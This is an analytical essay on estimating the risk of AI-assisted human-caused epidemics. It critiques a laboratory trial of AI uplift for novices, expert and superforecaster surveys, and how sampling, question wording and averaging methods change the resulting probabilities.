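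Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small for such a low success rate, calculating that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. With three more successes, the AI group's success rate would have been 9.1%, compared with 6.6% for the other group, and people might well have described the trial as weak evidence that AI helps.

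The results for single tasks include more successes.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the other group, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

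A risk model that multiplies average success rates can be badly wrong. Multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2% for the internet-only group (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12) and 2.0% for the AI group. Both results are far below the actual rates of completing all three tasks, and they wrongly put the AI group ahead. Multiplying treats the tasks as independent, but the same capable people tended to succeed at several of them, and nobody could attempt to produce the virus before succeeding with the cells.

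After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that the AI group had got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. AI most likely helped somewhat in mid-2025, but much less than most forecasters had expected.

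### Did superforecasters really do better?

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the results and the virologists' were furthest away. Parry and colleagues raise the possibility that forecasting skill matters more than laboratory knowledge, but they say that one noisy result can't establish this, and their own tests support that caution.

| Comparison | Group of participants | Medians | p-value |
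|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and all other forecasters | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Virologists and all other forecasters | Internet and AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet and AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups don't really differ. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare means, while the figures they report beside the p-values match the groups' medians. A few very high answers can make means so noisy that a t-test fails to detect a real difference between typical members of two groups. The high p-values therefore don't show that the groups agreed.

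Parry and colleagues also checked how often their results recurred by using a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the actual respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems generous because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order.

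All the median forecasts for the AI group were too high, so the lowest was the closest. The ranking therefore shows who gave the lowest forecasts, but not necessarily who forecasts best. The experts' combined medians of 20% and 40% almost exactly match the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. If those assumptions had been right, the experts' forecasts would have been the most accurate by a wide margin.

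Ranking individuals gives slightly stronger evidence that the virologists forecast less accurately. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and the top fifth were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance of all 17 virologists missing the top 15. But all twelve questions were about the same novices in the same laboratory, so a virologist who overestimated novices would have scored poorly on many of the questions.

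In the tournament, experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did, assigning two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes. Superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did on both the tournament's benchmarks and the trial, which made their forecasts less accurate on the benchmarks and more accurate on the trial.

### How respondents changed their forecasts

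Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, so the median change was zero. The trial's results are a plausible reason more people lowered their forecasts than raised them, although respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

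The fall is small enough for rounding and dropouts to matter. Parry and colleagues report a first-round median of 0.3% for all 77 respondents in their text, but a footnote implies that one of their charts shows 0.2%.

Respondents' hypothetical answers suggest that a trial result should have changed their forecasts more than it did. They put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of participants in a 2026 trial succeeded with AI, a fivefold uplift, and at 0.3% if only 5% did. In the real trial, 5% succeeded, compared with the 27% the median forecaster had expected, but the median risk forecast fell by only a third. This smaller change can be reasonable because the hypothetical trial would use models from 2026, while the real one used models that would be about three years old by the time of the outbreak in question.

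Many respondents also seem to have thought that novices' skill was only a small part of the risk. They lowered their forecasts that novices could complete the whole process of making a virus noticeably more than they lowered their forecasts of an outbreak.

Respondents then forecast how the AI group would do if Active Site repeated the trial. The median forecast was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, a rate in that range would mean exactly five successes. The narrow range shows that respondents agreed, but a trial of this size could not confirm such a precise figure. If the true rate were 7%, a repeat would find between 2 and 10 successes (3% to 13%) about 95% of the time, so it could hardly distinguish the 2026 forecast from the 2030 one.

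The 7% forecast may prove too low. After one small trial, respondents who had expected 27% with mid-2025 models expected 7% with models a year newer. The models have improved greatly since, and wrong advice, one of the obstacles in 2025, has become less common.

No repeat or larger laboratory trial appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, explains in the post for METR why such studies lag behind the models. Four people worked on the trial full time for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well. Righetti would like a new trial about every six months.

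### Why test scores and laboratory results diverged

Another experiment from February 2026 helps explain the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

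This study has its own weaknesses. Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did all the written and multiple-choice sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks either with AI or without it. The comparison with experts also favours the novices, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss because of these weaknesses.

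The models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a written test, a novice who copies the model's answer gets the model's score, so the fourfold increase may mostly measure how good the models are. Copying doesn't work in a laboratory, where the novice has to carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help.

The novices in Active Site's trial struggled with this. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but requested the right ones at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them, a mistake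 similar to the forecasters'.

Lack of practical skill is only part of the explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet novices did much better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. They did badly at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences and materials. Those choices are closer to what written tests measure, and better models could help with them directly.

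*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two experiments, concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It adds that neither experiment tested a novice who uses AI for planning and leaves the laboratory work to trained staff or automated equipment. The trial's low success rate would be weak evidence of how often such a novice would succeed.

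Righetti gives other reasons why a trial could underestimate how much AI helps outside the laboratory. People may need more than eight weeks to learn to use a model well, and other developers may build tools that make it more useful. The trial covered only novices, and AI might help teams of experts more. If so, forecasters who overestimated the trial result may have been less wrong about how much AI would help an attacker.

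Two surveys and several benchmarks provide decent evidence that forecasters underestimate AI on tests, but only one trial suggests that they overestimate it in practice. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science, so the overestimate may have little to do with AI. Some respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey may also have overcorrected, since news that o3 had matched the best virologists was already months old by then.

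The early pass on the VCT should by itself raise respondents' estimates of epidemic risk, while the laboratory results should lower them. A respondent who corrects only one of these two forecasting errors could end up with a less accurate estimate than before.

### From short-term accuracy to rare epidemics

The 15 people who best predicted the trial disagreed widely about the baseline risk of an epidemic, so their figure lacks the support that agreement would have given it. Their median was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. With so few people and so much disagreement, the difference between the two medians means little.

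The tournament had far more participants and produced the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant.

This could mean that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't help people forecast rare disasters, or that the resolved questions didn't show who had that skill. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If luck also produced most of the differences between individual scores, those scores would show little correlation with anything else, even if skill mattered a great deal.

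Superforecasters and experts showed some skill in the tournament, as both did much better than well-educated members of the public. The median of participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good argument for asking a group. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

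The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule would also do well on epidemics in most years, but it would be useless for deciding how much to spend on preventing them. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, that will favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1.

Forecasts of more common events can be tested sooner and better. By 2030, it will be clear whether both groups in the tournament were right to expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. If they were, that would show some understanding of how outbreaks spread and how well health systems contain them, but it would reveal very little about how many people would start an outbreak deliberately.

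## How sampling, wording and averaging shape the numbers

How much to trust a figure like 0.3% depends largely on how researchers obtained it. They chose whom to invite, and some of those people accepted. Each respondent read a definition and gave a very small number, and the researchers combined these answers into a single figure. Each of these steps can change the result, some severalfold.

### Who gets asked

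No register of biosecurity experts exists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them. They invite people they find through workshops, think tanks and referrals, and many decline. Experts are usually asked to answer separately in their own time, and *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical researchers question experts, notes that response to this method is often low. Meetings get better engagement but are expensive and hard to schedule.

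The survey about Active Site's laboratory trial shows how much refusals could matter. A quarter of the 77 people who answered Parry and colleagues put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1% or more. Suppose that people with such high estimates were three times as likely as everyone else to accept the invitation. Counting each of them as a third of a person corrects for this, and lowers the median from 0.3% to roughly 0.08%. If they were only a third as likely to accept, counting each of them three times raises the median to 1%. (The lower figure assumes that answers between the published quartiles are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.)

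An upward bias seems more likely, because many people who work on AI and biosecurity chose the field out of worry. But people with access to classified intelligence rarely answer public surveys, and outsiders can't know whether they are more or less worried. Random sampling error adds uncertainty even if the sample is unbiased. On the same assumption about spacing, a 95% interval for the median of 77 such answers runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

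An easy remedy would be to ask everyone who declines to join the panel for just their estimate of the baseline risk, and to publish how their answers compare with the panel's. Researchers could also report how many people they invited from each kind of employer, so that readers can see which kinds mostly refused.

Some people also worked on more than one of these studies. Luca Righetti co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, and his risk model at GovAI draws on it. Another co-author, Seth Donoughe, is at SecureBio, which developed the virology test in the survey's best-known scenario. Righetti thanks Donoughe and two other co-authors of the survey, James Black and Ezra Karger, for discussions about the model. Righetti also co-wrote Active Site's trial, and the institute then surveyed forecasters about the trial's results. These records show shared authorship and advice,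 but not shared funding. The institute's summary describes respondents only by type, so it is unclear whether any of them judged tests made by their own employer.

It isn't clear whether having a small circle of people design these surveys pushes the estimates up or down. The designers may share a worry, which could raise the estimates, but they may also share a blind spot, in which case no survey would cover the route they all missed. The best argument for relying on this circle is that few people know enough to design these studies, and outsiders might write useless questions. Having a sceptic from outside the circle write some of the scenarios would test whether the choice of designers affects the results.

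### What counts as an epidemic

A person who accepts the invitation next has to read a definition, and the main studies define the outcome quite differently.

| Forecast | Deaths | Or damage of | Accidents count? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's survey (2005) | "numerous" | – | no | 5 or 10 years |
| The institute's 2025 survey | over 100,000 | – | unclear | 2028 |
| Laboratory-trial survey | at least 100,000 | $1 trillion | yes | 2028 |
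| Righetti's model | over 10,000 | – | no | any one year |
| AI risk panel, weapons and cyberattacks | over 1 million | $100 billion | no | about 5 years |

Counting accidents or financial damage can only raise a probability, and a higher death threshold can only lower it, but the size of these effects is harder to estimate. Righetti expects most lone-wolf epidemics to be very large, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. If that is a 90% range, about 95% of the epidemics in the model would also pass the institute's threshold, so applying that threshold would lower the annual risk only from 0.15% to 0.14%.

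The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought about size differently. They expected 2 deliberate attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and about 0.19 with more than 100,000. The expected number of attacks therefore fell about elevenfold when the threshold rose a hundredfold, or roughly threefold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Using Righetti's threshold instead of the institute's could therefore change a forecast very little or by a factor of three, depending on how big people think these epidemics would be.

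Respondents may also answer a looser question than the one asked. The tournament's threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, means the death of 99.99994% of a population of 8 billion. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post by Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would be much more likely. Grilo suggested asking about several levels of loss in between. Researchers could do the same for epidemics. Asking each respondent about 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths would let them convert forecasts from one study's definition to another's and identify anyone who rated a deadlier outcome as more likely than a less deadly one.

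### Telling 0.01% from 0.1%

Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten thousand. They also tend to avoid percentages below 1, even when told they may use them. When someone thinks an epidemic is "possible but very unlikely", the form of the question can determine what number they give.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

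The difference in answers looks like anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled toward a number they have just seen. People given a percentage scale tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people shown the odds of being killed by lightning or becoming president tend to think of one in millions. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had more effect. Giving some people the examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with more common events, would separate the two effects.

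Applying a factor of 750,000 to the biorisk surveys would be wrong. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and the size of the original effect had surprised the institute. Even a thousandth of that factor, 750, would be larger than any difference between the groups' forecasts of epidemics.

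The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of mass atrocities, reports research by Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others on geopolitical forecasts. They found that forcing forecasts into words or a few broad categories made them less accurate, that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, and that precision was especially valuable for very rare events. The fine distinctions that good forecasters draw therefore contain information. It is hard to test whether this holds for probabilities as low as 0.01%, because doing so takes an enormous number of questions. If a thousand independent events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, compared with 90% if each has a 0.01% chance. Seeing none of the thousand happen would therefore favor the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1.

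Morris describes two ways round this: checking whether a person's tiny probabilities contradict one another, and having forecasters judge simulated worlds where researchers know the true probability. The institute was also testing comparison questions, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on the post, proposed asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a narrower estimate. These methods deserve more use than the ones experts find comfortable. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical specialists preferred a scale that combined words and numbers to any method they had used before, but the scale had hardly any room for probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

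Very low answers have a separate weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed.

A respondent might put the risk at 0.005%, the lower quartile in the laboratory-trial survey, because they think amateurs can't do the laboratory work. If there is a 1% chance that this reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is 0.99 × 0.005% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.015%. That is three times the original answer, and two thirds of it comes from the possibility of being wrong. The same correction barely changes an answer of 0.3%. This is a reason to distrust the bottom quarter of the panel more than the middle, unless those respondents had already allowed for their own mistakes.

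### From many answers to one

In the laboratory-trial survey, the median was 0.3%, with quartiles of 0.005% and 1%. If three respondents had given these answers, their arithmetic mean would be about 0.44% and their geometric mean about 0.11%.

| Average | Calculation | Result | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle answer | 0.3% | 300 |
| Mean | (0.005% + 0.3% + 1%) ÷ 3 | 0.44% | 435 |
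| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.005% × 0.3% × 1% | 0.11% | 115 |

The mean is nearly four times the geometric mean, although both use every answer. The mean depends on differences in percentage points, so the 1% answer affects it most. The 0.005% answer lowers the geometric mean more than the 1% answer raises it, because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and 0.005% is one-sixtieth of 0.3% while 1% is only about three times 0.3%.

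Which average to use depends on why the respondents disagree. If one of the three has the right picture of the world, and each is equally likely to be the one, the overall probability is the mean of their estimates. The mean is also the natural choice for calculating expected deaths. If all three are making noisy estimates of the same number, and tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by some number of percentage points, the geometric mean is a better estimate. The median is the safest description of what the panel thinks, but a weaker guide to action, because it ignores how bad things are if the worried respondents are right.

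The real panel's mean must be higher than its median of 0.3%. The top quarter of respondents answered 1% or more and the next quarter 0.3% or more, so the mean can't be below about 0.33%. It could be far higher, since a single respondent out of 77 who answered 20% would add 0.26 percentage points.

A single answer of zero makes a geometric mean zero, so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, left out such answers. On four extinction questions, zeros made up 3% to 6% of all answers, and between two thirds and all of them came from superforecasters. Leaving them out therefore removed the least worried members of the less worried group and raised the average. Replacing each zero with a tiny number also affects the average, which then depends on whether the analyst picks one in a million or one in a billion.

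Another option is to give more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. Suppose the test gave our three respondents weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, with the most weight on the lowest answer. The weighted mean would be 0.19% instead of 0.44%, and the weighted geometric mean 0.03% instead of 0.11%. Weighting can therefore change the result more than the choice between mean and median does, so it should be based on a good test.

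Parry and colleagues came close to this when they looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the trial. They scored forecasts with a rule that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. They acknowledge that choosing the top fifth was arbitrary, though they also tried other cut-offs. After learning the trial's results, these 15 gave a median of 0.10%, compared with 0.2% for the wider panel, so using only their forecasts would have halved the final figure. But predicting how novices will perform is only a small part of predicting epidemics.

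Karger and colleagues note that feedback on extreme risks is slow and that good short-term proxies are hard to find. Many of the tournament's short-run questions failed as proxies because, according to Morris, experts and superforecasters often agreed on them while disagreeing sharply about the disasters they were meant to foreshadow. The outcomes therefore could not favour either side. Useful test questions would draw different answers from respondents who are worried about these disasters and those who are not. Even poor test questions would catch respondents who misread the form or contradict themselves, and that alone might justify asking a few.

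### How much evidence lies underneath

Averaging survey answers cannot add information that the respondents lacked. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues examined the evidence available at the end of 2024 and found studies that were new, often speculative, or weak in method and transparency. They reviewed four exercises in which people used language models to plan biological attacks. One involved only three small groups of students and had no comparison group using the internet alone. Two, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant benefit from AI. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to judge it. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues also found that researchers in AI safety and in the older field of biorisk management rarely cited each other.

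The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that winter had little more to work from, so a sceptic can fairly say the survey measured how specialists extrapolate from almost no evidence.

Part of the critique is out of date. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a reply to the paper, points out that by April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high" risk level, and that in May Anthropic reported trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold. This doesn't refute the earlier conclusion, and Peppin and colleagues had themselves called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk from future models. But their paper isn't evidence that AI is harmless today, because it assessed models that nobody uses any more.

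The criticisms of method have held up better. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues still found small samples and missing control groups. They want experiments large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold benefit. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect is small enough to be safe, since "not significant" may only mean that the study was too small. Active Site's trial does fairly well by that standard. When Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together, the 95% range for AI's effect on a typical task of this kind had an upper limit of 2.62 times. That is reasonable evidence against a fivefold benefit for novices with mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a doubling.

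Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, draws on hundreds of papers in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) to examine what evaluations of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio, which builds such tests, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into changes in actual risk is an open question. Experts at a January 2026 meeting, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), thought that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard even to set a credible baseline for measuring AI's contribution.

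This directly affects the institute's best-known forecast, which gave respondents a benchmark result and asked about an epidemic, leaving them to judge all the steps in between for themselves. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) statistically estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. They found that many tasks no longer help to tell models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. A forecast conditional on a score that every leading model now exceeds can't be used to tell which of those models is more dangerous.

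Turner seems to think the evidence is improving. An earlier commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette*, called the two experiments with novices published in February 2026 the most rigorous attempts so far to move the subject from theory to data. New experiments could replace some of the guesswork about what novices can do, but forecasters would still have to guess who would attack.

### The case for asking anyway

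Righetti answers such criticism by arguing that a written estimate at least shows which premises people disagree about. Words alone would be worse, because people understand phrases such as "very likely" in different ways (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that numbers, with or without words, helped readers separate low probabilities from high ones better than words alone. Numbers also made readers less prone to treat an uncertain statement as fifty-fifty.

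Deciding whether to fund a safeguard implies a judgment about probabilities, even if no one estimates them. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. At that rate, a safeguard costing $1 billion a year is worth the money if it prevents at least 120 expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, this means lowering the annual risk by 0.12 percentage points. A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the reduction would be smaller than that.

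The main objection to this defence is that readers trust a published number more than they would a private hunch. Newspapers and academic papers, for example, repeated Lugar's percentages without the caveats. Righetti's report recommends explaining how forecasters reached their figures, updating them as evidence arrives, and showing the range of expert opinion. For the $1 billion safeguard, the range matters more than any single figure. If the safeguard removed the entire baseline risk, it would clearly be worth the money by the median or mean of the three respondents' estimates above, but narrowly not worth it by the geometric mean.
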